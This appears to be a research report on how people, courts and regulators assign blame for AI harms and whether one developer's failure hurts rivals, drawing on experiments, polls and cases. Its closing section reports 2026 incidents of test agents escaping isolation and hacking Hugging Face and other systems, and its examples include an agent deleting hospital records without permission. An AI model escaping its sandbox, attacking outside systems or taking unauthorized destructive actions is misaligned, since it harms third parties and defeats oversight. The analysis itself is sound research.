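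But Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between how much fault their mock jurors assigned to an AI system and how much mind they saw in AI (correlations of 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, neither clearly different from zero). This may be compatible with Joo's finding, because Joo asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen's team asked about the AI systems people used every day. A juror might see no mind in her own chatbot and still think that an agent that deletes a firm's data without permission has made a bad decision.

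### The same mistake by a person and by a machine

Some experiments have tested whether people blame an AI less than they would blame a person for the same act. Carro and Lagnado did this by swapping the roles of the AI and a human, Brown. When the AI told Brown to "generate money quickly" and he decided to hack the bank, his average blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it made the same decision. The gap was wider when the hacker was only following orders, with ratings of 87 for a human and 47 for an AI.

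Stuart and Kneer asked 513 people about a decision that put others at risk, made by a person, a corporation or an AI. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports that participants blamed the AI less than the person or the corporation when the decision caused harm. They also blamed the AI less after a bad outcome than after a neutral one, although harm normally increases blame. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people who hear of real harm look for a human who can answer for it. Nguyen's team describes blame in this experiment as relatively similar for the three, so the differences were probably modest.

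Companies may benefit from this leniency. In experiments on hiring discrimination, Bigman and co-authors found that people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they were less likely to see prejudice behind it. They were also less willing to hold the company liable. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that consumers reacted less harshly to a brand when a harmful error was made by an algorithm rather than an employee. They reacted more harshly when the algorithm seemed more human. If that also holds for chatbots, giving a chatbot a friendly name could shift a little blame to the AI and still damage the brand.

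Studies of car crashes differ on whether people blame a machine more or less than a human driver. Awad and co-authors described fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, but when both did, people blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in its place. Hong told 248 people about accidents caused by either a self-driving car or a human driver, and they blamed the self-driving car more, especially when the victim died. People seem to prefer blaming a negligent human in the car to blaming the software. When there isn't one, they may judge the machine more harshly than a person because they expect it to drive better.

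The same could happen at the hospital. If a clerk carelessly approved the deletion of the records, people might focus their blame on the clerk and forgive A. If nobody at the hospital did anything wrong, people could blame only the agent and its maker.

### What makes people choose one target over another

Nguyen's team tested Malle's two conditions for blaming a party for an unintended harm, which are that the party had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. Mock jurors judged whether the victim, the deployer and the user had each helped cause the harm, and usually also whether each met the two conditions. When one party met more conditions than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault in 84% of cases. Randomly shuffling the same fault percentages would have produced 58%.

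The two conditions were much worse at predicting how much fault each party got. When two parties met the same conditions, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of cases, compared with 27% by chance. So a developer can use these conditions to predict fairly well that people will blame it more than a user who could have done nothing, but not whether it will get 50% of the blame or 80%.

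People also consider intent and control when they assign blame. When Carro and Lagnado's first group of participants explained their ratings, they mentioned what the parties intended or could foresee in 26% of the explanations, how independently the parties had acted in 20%, and that someone had broken a rule in 18%. This fits the shift in blame from Brown to the AI when the AI, not Brown, chose to commit the crime.

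Participants thought the developer that had ignored its own test results was better able to foresee the hacking than the one that had not tested properly (81 against 62), yet they blamed the two about equally. People apparently expect developers to look for dangers, so a developer cannot reduce its blame by staying ignorant. Concern for their reputation may therefore give developers a reason to test their products, but only if the public finds out afterwards what tests they did.

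In Nguyen's experiment, jurors blamed the AI more often in the stories where the researchers had made its deployer partly responsible for the harm. In those stories, 37% of responses gave the AI some fault for deleting a business's data, and 40% did for leaking a confidential manuscript. Where the deployer had not helped to cause the harm, the figures were 16% for a scam using a cloned voice and 10% for a harmful weight-loss plan.

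Naming a company might also matter, but none of these experiments compared a well-known developer with an anonymous one. The closest evidence is the strong effect of adding an unnamed developer to the story about the bank. This suggests that leaving the developer out of a news report about "an AI agent" protects the developer, and that readers direct their anger at the agent or its user instead.

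### Whether blaming AI lets companies escape

Critics have long worried that people will blame the wrong party when a complicated machine fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called the human operator who takes this blame a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

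In one of Elish's examples, the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's operators received much of the early blame for failing to notice that a valve had stuck open. But the light in their control room showed only that the machinery had received a signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed. At the hospital, the crumple zone would be a nurse who clicked "approve" on a clean-up that the agent had described as routine.

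People can also blame the AI itself instead of the company. Fortune (2026) argues that phrases such as "going rogue" suit AI companies, because people who think that agents act on their own will hold humans less responsible for what the agents do. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) similarly argues that criticism of individual users draws attention away from corporations and governments. It cites the fans who turned on the singer Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video.

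Nguyen's experiment offers the most direct test of where the blame goes once people can no longer put it on the AI. Three jurors who judged the story of the leaked manuscript began with identical answers but changed them in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | not allowed |
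| Another's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | not allowed |
| A third's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | not allowed |

The juror who moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer treated the AI much as the law treats an employee, whose share of fault the employer must normally answer for. The juror who gave the deployer 47% kept the shares of the three remaining parties in proportion (40 ÷ 85 is about 47%). The third lowered the deployer's share from 40% to 30% and more than doubled the victim's.

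In 71 of the 97 responses that had given the AI some fault (73%), some of that fault shifted to the victim or the user. If a fair shift is one that keeps the parties' shares in proportion, blame shifted unfairly in 27% of responses. In a real trial, the shift could cost the victim money, because American courts usually reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that an AI system cannot be morally responsible and that companies may hide behind it. But they think it a mistake to dismiss public blame of AI as scapegoating, because the complaints contain clues about what went wrong. They divide the complaints into three types, each with its own remedy:

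- **Ignorance:** people say they don't understand how the system reached its decision, which suggests that its makers or deployers should explain it better.
- **Diminished control:** people say the system overruled them or that they could not stop it, which suggests that someone has given it too much authority.
- **Condemnation:** people say the system did something it should never do, which suggests a fault in its design, its training or the decision to use it.

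If the nurse said she had tried to stop the deletion and couldn't, her complaint would be of the second type. An investigator would ask why A had built an agent without a working stop button or, if there was one, why the hospital had not given her access to it. Although she blamed only "the AI", her complaint would lead the investigator to the right people.

The proposal is plausible but untested. Killoran and Park draw their three types from earlier research and do not show that sorting complaints this way helps investigators find the cause more often. People also complain about what they can see. A nurse would notice a missing stop button but not a flaw in how A had trained the agent. Complaints may therefore reveal more about the hospital's procedures than about the developer's, which would repeat the problem Elish described.

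Their main example shows that companies do not always want people to blame the AI. In 2023 the families of dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had wrongly denied them care. UnitedHealth replied that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers had made every decision. Blaming the software might make a company look less heartless, but the company would also be admitting that it had let a machine overrule doctors.

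The polls and experiments give little support to the fear that companies will escape blame altogether. Participants in Joo's study assigned even the likeable "Tony" only a tenth of the responsibility, and the negligent developer in the story about the bank got more blame than the AI that had robbed it. Companies are probably blamed somewhat less when software makes a mistake that an employee might have made, and less still when there is a careless user to blame. A would find it harder to blame the hospital for the lost records once investigators published what A's own tests had found.

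## Whether the public tells AI systems and AI companies apart

People who blame Developer A for the lost records may also doubt Developer B, especially if they can't tell the two apart. Experiments have found that people readily generalize from one AI system to others. Yet Americans who know particular AI companies give them very different ratings. Both can be true because people can prefer one company to another and still think less of both after one fails.

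### From one AI system to the next

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on how people react when AI makes mistakes in government work. They preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting data. In one, 205 Americans read a story, based on a real case, in which the state of Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had set the new hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

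The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The gap was also about half a point in two similar experiments, one with a nationally representative sample (4.81 versus 4.30) and one with people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 versus 4.78). In another experiment, 502 people took a 16-question test on AI. Those who scored well generalized from the algorithm's failure about as much as those who scored badly.

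Longoni and her co-authors think this happens because people see AI systems as an outgroup, a group they do not belong to, and tend to think the members of an outgroup are all alike. The 502 participants rated how similar algorithms, or people, doing this kind of work were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people scored 4.46. This perceived similarity accounted statistically for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in their expectations of failure.

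These doubts could affect what people do. Parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes with family benefits said they would be less likely to apply for such benefits if their own state used an algorithm. They averaged 3.97 on a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", compared with 2.93 among parents who had read about a person's mistakes.

These results are harder to interpret because everyone in the experiments read about a failure. A participant who already thought algorithms were worse than people at this work would have given the second algorithm a high rating even without the story. To measure generalization directly, researchers also need a group that doesn't read about a failure.

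### One chatbot's misconduct and the reputation of the rest

In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, 720 Americans read about a chatbot assistant or a human personal assistant in an office. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software and used the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which got coworkers into trouble. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and the day passed normally. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind, were to behave immorally.

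The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of only assistants.

| Who was rated for immorality | After the normal day | After the misconduct | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
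| Ezal, as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal, as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, people generalized from the human assistant as well as from the chatbot. The rise was larger for chatbots in general (1.19) than for human assistants (0.82), but the difference was not statistically significant. A clear difference appeared only in the second experiment, where Ezal's misconduct damaged the standing of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

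Manoli and her co-authors call this a double standard, but it applies only to how far opinion moved. Even after the misconduct, people rated AIs as less immoral than humans (3.61 against 4.15). "Humans in general" is also an enormous group that includes the participants and everyone they know. When the human group was a single occupation, people did generalize. They may treat "AI" more like an occupation than like a whole population, which would be a problem for a developer that wants people to judge its system separately.

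The culprit still suffered most. The rise for AIs in general was about 39% of the rise for Ezal.

The averages are more reliable than some of the paper's descriptions of them. According to the text, misconduct in the first experiment raised the chatbot's own immorality rating more than the human assistant's, but the averages show the opposite. Participants also rated how likely the assistants were to behave well, and one of those averages must be wrong, because the overall score for human assistants (4.71) is higher than both of the group scores it combines (4.40 and 4.63). The immorality averages for the groups don't have this problem.

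The story was also rather odd, since few people have used a chatbot that makes up excuses for being slow. The researchers excluded the roughly 18% of recruits who could not correctly say whether the assistant was an AI or a human.

### Why people generalize from AI errors

In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues report four more experiments in which people generalized more from AI errors than from similar human errors. They attribute this to people's belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Longoni and her co-authors cite an earlier, consistent finding that after bad advice, people lost more confidence in an algorithm than in a human adviser, unless the algorithm could learn.

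The two explanations suggest different remedies. If hospital managers think all AI agents are alike, B needs to show how its agent differs from A's. If they think agents never learn, B might do better to show what it changed after A's failure. But the belief that AI cannot learn mainly explains why managers might expect A's agent to repeat its mistake. To worry about B's agent, they must also assume it has the same weakness, so Dai and colleagues' explanation probably depends partly on the idea that AIs are alike.

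Some people generalize more than others. In one experiment by Longoni and colleagues, participants rated their discomfort with new technology from 1 to 5. The difference between how much they generalized about algorithms and about people was statistically clear only among those who scored above 3.17, slightly below the average of 3.41.

Human oversight removed the gap in another experiment. Participants rated the chance of further mistakes at 5.39 when a second algorithm would make the final decision, 4.60 when a person would decide alone, and 4.30 when the algorithm would only help a person decide. Developer B might therefore reassure hospitals by having a member of staff approve every deletion, although this would reduce the labour savings that make an agent worth buying.

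### When the systems have different makers

These experiments compare AIs with humans and do not name rival AI companies, so none of them shows that a failure at OpenAI lowers trust in Anthropic. A participant who read about Arkansas could also have assumed that Kentucky had bought the same program, in which case it was reasonable to expect the same mistakes.

Longoni and her co-authors partly tested this possibility with 403 people. They told some participants that different states rely on different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common. The expected chance of failure for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the rating for a person (4.45). This also weakens the objection that participants just thought algorithms were bad at the job, because learning about the contractors should not have changed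 that opinion.

The result is encouraging for developers that want people to judge them separately, but the experiment used an unusually strong message, that the algorithms would be hard to put in one group at all. B could not honestly make that claim if it trains its agent by much the same methods as A. It could say only that a different company had built the agent, and the experiment did not test whether that alone is enough.

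In a smaller experiment, 299 people read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. They rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands, so they generalized less from one brand to another than from one algorithm to another. However, they assumed that the brand's decisions came mostly from its human staff. An AI company is a brand whose product is an algorithm, so readers might react to its failure as they would to a brand's or to an algorithm's, perhaps depending on whether the headline mentions "OpenAI" or "an AI agent".

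An experiment that named the developers could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly divide people into four groups. Three would read the same story about an agent that deletes a hospital's records, with the agent belonging to OpenAI, to Anthropic or to an unnamed company. The fourth would read something unrelated. Everyone would then rate OpenAI, Anthropic and a company that sells no AI. The effect of OpenAI's failure on Anthropic would be:

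effect on Anthropic = Anthropic's average rating after the OpenAI story − its average rating after the unrelated story

A negative result would mean spillover, and a positive one would mean a contrast effect. If the company that sells no AI lost just as much, the story probably made people think worse of business in general. Researchers could also vary the cause, telling some people that the fault came from a method every developer uses and others that the company skipped a test its rivals run. Half the participants should rate "AI companies" before the named firms and half afterwards, because question order mattered in Bless and Schwarz's experiment.

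The groups would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For an effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, that is 392 per group. For an effect of 0.1 it is 1,568. A study with 100 people per group could easily find nothing even if a small but costly spillover existed. And even a large experiment would measure what people think a few minutes after reading a story, which may not last.

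### Which AI companies people have heard of

People can hardly judge a company on its own record if they have never heard of it. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which of ten technology companies they had heard of. The list also included an invented company, Moros. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of it, so few people were ticking names at random.

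Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults a similar question about AI products, usually with the company's name beside the product's.

| Company | Had heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues) | Had heard of the product (Verasight) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | 83% (Gemini) |
| Microsoft | at least 92% | 66% (Copilot) |
| Meta | at least 92% | 67% (Meta AI / Llama) |
| OpenAI | 74% | 90% (ChatGPT) |
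| Anthropic | 47% | 51% (Claude) |
| DeepSeek | 42% | 31% (DeepSeek) |
| xAI | 15% | 51% (Grok) |

The surveys differ in date and sample, so small differences between the columns mean little. The large gap for xAI probably reflects the wording, because Verasight's list mentioned both Grok and Elon Musk, who founded the company. Someone who read that Grok had caused an accident might think worse of Musk without connecting the accident to xAI. Similarly, some people know ChatGPT but not OpenAI.

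Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of Anthropic was 20 percentage points higher among Democrats than Republicans, 26 points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than among those with no education beyond high school, and about 12 points higher among men than women. The gaps for OpenAI were smaller, at 10, 20 and 8.5 points respectively.

Even people who recognize a company's name may know little about it. When Verasight asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the US government more to judge a model's safety, 14% chose Anthropic and 30% chose the government. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

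Yet people will judge AI companies as a group. When Verasight asked whether AI companies do more good than harm, without offering "don't know" as an answer, 27% said more good, 37% said more harm and 37% said about equal amounts of both. About half the sample had not heard of Claude, so many respondents could name few of the companies they were judging. Some may have been thinking mainly of ChatGPT.

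If people think of ChatGPT when they hear "AI", a failure at OpenAI could harm the category more than the same failure at a lesser-known developer. Roehm and Tybout's finding about typical brands suggests this, but the restaurant experiment, in which the minor chain's outbreak did the wider damage, suggests the opposite. Which result applies may depend on whether people know OpenAI well enough to blame something particular about it, which seems doubtful for many ChatGPT users.

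### How people rate the companies they know

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the companies most on Americans' minds. In 2026, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). Raters clearly viewed the two companies differently.

The ranking leaves out the opinions of people who do not know the companies. According to Axios, Harris first asked 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst, which produced a list of the 100 most visible companies. It then surveyed 18,523 others, who rated only companies they said they were very or somewhat familiar with. Each company's score comes from about 325 people. Axios says each person rated three companies on seven qualities, while The Harris Poll (2026) says each person rated two companies on six qualities.

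Anthropic's score therefore reflects the views of people who know the company, who differ from the general public. Harris weights its results to match the adult population by characteristics such as age, but weighting cannot account for what people who have never heard of Anthropic would think of it. A broader group of people probably rated OpenAI, so some of the gap between 15th and 68th may come from differences in who rated each company.

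Leaving these people out could also hide spillover. Suppose half the public knows B. After A's failure, they rate B only two points lower, because they have reasons to think it is careful. The other half would rate B eight points lower if they came across it, because they would know only that it makes AI. A poll of people familiar with B would show a fall of two points, although the average fall across the public would be five.

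*Few People Trust AI*, an analysis by the reputation consultancy Caliber, also suggests that being well known is different from being trusted. Meta had the lowest trust score of the big technology companies (61 out of 100), although three-quarters of respondents had heard of it. Caliber contrasts Meta's standing with that of Anthropic and Mistral AI among the few respondents who knew them. An admired company that few people recognize may have little protection when the public turns against AI, because most people don't already have a good opinion of it.

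Opinions formed before a company took up AI also affect its rating. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reported that Americans trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI more than Meta, ByteDance and X, which they knew mainly for social media. Stigma dilution, which helped Vergne's arms makers, seems to do little for an AI company whose other business is unpopular.

Ratings of AI products vary too. In May 2026, Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* (2026) gave Google's Gemini a reputation score of 61.2 and ChatGPT 58.3, while the average for eleven consumer AI brands was 49.4. The survey had only 302 respondents, so the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT could easily be chance. ChatGPT's high place among AI brands is consistent with OpenAI's low place in the Harris ranking. People can like a chatbot and distrust its maker, and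 the Harris ranking rates the firm instead of the product and compares it with all kinds of companies.

YouGov (2026) found that 33.7% of people who had recently used generative AI preferred ChatGPT, 18.2% preferred Gemini and 8.2% preferred Microsoft's Copilot. These users can tell the products apart well enough to have a favourite, but they may still expect a serious fault in one to be present in another.

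### Ratings that move together

Ratings of several AI companies have already shifted in the same direction, though along party lines. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points, and Axios reports that it also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. The Harris Poll attributes the change partly to the Trump administration's support for AI and partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and the concentration of power.

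John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, described Anthropic as the exception, and its partisan gap was only one point. But The Washington Times (2026) notes that Anthropic entered the poll for the first time that year. The poll therefore can't show whether its gap had changed. A larger gap would have been unsurprising, because Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

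This common shift is not evidence of spillover from a failure, because companies' ratings can move together when one event affects them all directly, as well as when people generalize from one company to another. The president's support for AI is such an event. The owners of X and Meta may also have changed their standing with each party for reasons unrelated to AI. And if Republicans' ratings rise while Democrats' fall, a company's overall score may hardly change.

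To see the effect of an AI failure, one would want ratings of each company from shortly before and shortly after it. Harris finished collecting its ratings on 3 March, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of the incidents of summer 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September followed the incidents, but the published results concern AI companies as a group. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* (2026) reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August. If the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.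 Even if opinion did worsen, the change could not be attributed to OpenAI's agents alone, because other news that month included an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the danger of AI and calls from the companies themselves for a slowdown.

Pollsters often ask about the leaders of AI companies as a group, as YouGov did in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026). Ratings on such a question could fall because people think worse of every company's leaders, or because they think much worse of only one company's leaders.

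Repeating the Harris ratings after the incidents would help only if the changes were large enough to detect. If individual ratings of a company typically vary by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, a score based on 325 ratings could rise or fall by up to about three points between two years by chance. A smaller spillover could go unnoticed at any one company, but a similar fall at several uninvolved companies would be more convincing.

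### The same ranking with lower ratings

A ranking shows which company people prefer, but not how much one company's failure affects the others. A simple way to separate the two is to divide any change in a developer's rating into a shared part and a part of its own:

change in rating = s × change in opinion of AI developers + effect of the developer's own news

Here *s* measures how closely a developer's rating follows opinion of the whole category. If *s* is zero, people judge the developer entirely on its own record, and if it is one, the rating falls point for point with opinion of the category.

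The figures in this example are invented. Suppose A's agent deletes the hospital's records and general opinion of AI developers falls by ten points. B is well known for its safety work, so its *s* is low, while few people know much about C.

| Developer | Rating before | *s* | Shared loss | Loss from its own failure | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 75 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 71 |
| A | 60 | 0.6 | 6 | 12 | 42 |
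| C | 48 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 40 |

All three developers have lost standing, and their average fell from 61 to 51, but the ranking does not show this because their order is unchanged. People distinguish between the developers throughout, which the average alone could obscure, and they blame A for most of the standing it lost.

Anthropic's 15th place and OpenAI's 68th correspond to the "before" column. They show that informed people start with different opinions of the two companies, but they don't measure *s*. The experiments on AI systems suggest that *s* is above zero when people know nothing about who made each system. Telling people that the systems have different makers and little in common probably lowers it. No one has yet measured *s* for two rivals that people know by name.

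In the invented results, B's lead over A has grown from 15 points to 29, which should help B with a hospital that has already decided to buy an agent and is choosing between the two. But B's own rating has fallen by four points, which could lose it a hospital that is still deciding whether to use an agent at all. A legislator considering one rule for every developer might pay more attention to the ten-point fall in opinion of the whole group than to B's lead.

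## Who was punished after real AI incidents

Real incidents show what regulators, courts, customers and insurers do about a failure, rather than just what people say about it in experiments and polls. For Developer B, the important question is whether A's failure caused a penalty B faces. If a state passes a law on AI agents after A's agent destroys the hospital's records, B has suffered spillover only if the state would not otherwise have passed it.

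### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, immediately suspended Cruise's permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the department acted because of safety concerns and because Cruise had not disclosed full details of the crash. Cruise said it had shared the material promptly. The company stopped its driverless taxis across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding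 the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, ran driverless taxis on the same streets and kept its permits. In March 2024 another state regulator let it expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. By early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, and Tesla and Amazon's Zoox had started smaller services.

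The department could easily treat the two companies differently because it licensed each one separately. Cruise's failure to disclose the details was also no reason to suspect Waymo. The case resembles the software frauds, in which the closest rivals gained because the misconduct did not suggest that the rivals' own products were faulty.

Cruise's fall probably helped Waymo, but it probably wasn't the main cause of Waymo's success. Waymo lost its main competitor in San Francisco, and some of Cruise's passengers presumably switched. Much of Waymo's later growth, though, came in places such as Los Angeles, where Cruise had never opened to the public.

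The public might still have become more afraid of all driverless cars. AAA, the American motoring organization, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in one.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona |
| January 2022 | 55% | |
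| January 2023 | 68% | |
| January 2024 | 66% | California suspended Cruise |
| January 2025 | 61% | GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis |

Fear of self-driving cars rose by ten points after the Uber crash. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, links the rise to several recent incidents, including that crash. Arizona stopped only Uber's tests, and Waymo's chief executive said his company's cars would have handled the situation. Even so, the public seems to have grown warier of self-driving cars in general.

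Nothing similar appeared after Cruise's crash. Carey reports in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that fear had already spiked the year before and had not come down in 2024. Each survey covered about 1,000 drivers, so chance alone could produce a difference of about four points. The fall from 68% to 66% is therefore weak evidence that fear declined, but it makes a national rise of more than about two points unlikely. People in San Francisco may have reacted more strongly than drivers who had never seen a Cruise car.

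F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports the fall to 61% a year later. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13% over the same period. Cruise's collapse evidently did not stop opinion from improving a little.

In Michigan Business Network's *Recent incidents involving autonomous vehicles strike safety concerns among the public* (2024), a spokeswoman for AAA attributes the fear of self-driving cars mostly to well-publicized crashes that killed drivers who had been led to believe their cars could drive themselves. Those were ordinary cars with driver-assistance features, which still need an attentive human. If she is right, other companies' driver-assistance features hurt Waymo's reputation more than its closest rival did.

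California later imposed a rule on all driverless car companies. A 2024 law, in force since July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. The October crash was not the law's only cause, because San Francisco's fire department had already complained about both Cruise and Waymo cars getting in its way.

### Chatbots and young users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google because it had close ties to Character Technologies. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Each family sued the company whose chatbot its son had used. Character Technologies later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with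 Garcia and other families.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, raised chatbot harms directly with OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that he said he was "encouraged" after speaking with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bonta still sued the company over a different matter 14 months later.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, took a broader approach. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The orders did not imply that the companies had broken the law, because the FTC used a power meant for studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). All seven still had to use lawyers and staff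 time to respond, including companies that no family had sued over a death.

The FTC's list left out some AI developers, including Microsoft and Anthropic, which requires its users to be adults. The FTC had defined its category by a product and its young users, and several of the listed companies had also been criticized individually. Meta, for example, was criticized a month earlier, when Reuters reported that its internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

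State laws went further, because they also bind future companies. One California bill called letting children use inadequately protected companion chatbots "a reckless social experiment" (quoted by the law firm Kelley Drye, 2025). In October 2025 California's governor vetoed one bill as too broad but signed another, which requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. A similar New York law took effect the next month.

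In this case, the failures of particular companies helped cause the rules that others must now follow. Garcia campaigned for the California law and described her son's death to legislators. A careful company with a new companion chatbot must therefore follow rules that exist partly because of Character.AI. This burden is harder to call unfair, because any chatbot designed to feel like a friend carries some of the same risk. The law also reflects a wider worry about children and social media, so legislators might have passed something similar without the lawsuits.

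Individual companies still faced action after the new rules. On 14 October 2026 a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. There were eight attorneys general in the group, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### The intrusions of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then reported that its agents had attacked outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google also disclosed incidents. In late September OpenAI added that its models had unexpectedly interacted with American government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.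 It said the models had read only public information, as Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

Many of the official responses named only OpenAI:

- **US Senate:** Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of the company. He gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.
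- **Australia:** an inquiry in the country's parliament also concentrated on OpenAI.
- **State governments:** 15 states demanded explanations, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company.
- **Private litigants:** a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach.

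California followed on 16 November with a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. The suit asks the court to declare the company's conduct a public nuisance. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

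According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants to fine each defendant $2,500 per violation, and OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If the court counted each of those times as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial amount. The total could be far higher if the court also counted each misleading statement, but an order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models would probably cost the company more than the fines.

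OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Union Carbide's chairman similarly called the Bhopal disaster "an industry issue". A company at fault benefits if people see its failure as the whole industry's problem, so such statements are weak evidence that people see it that way. In OpenAI's case, however, other developers had admitted to incidents of their own.

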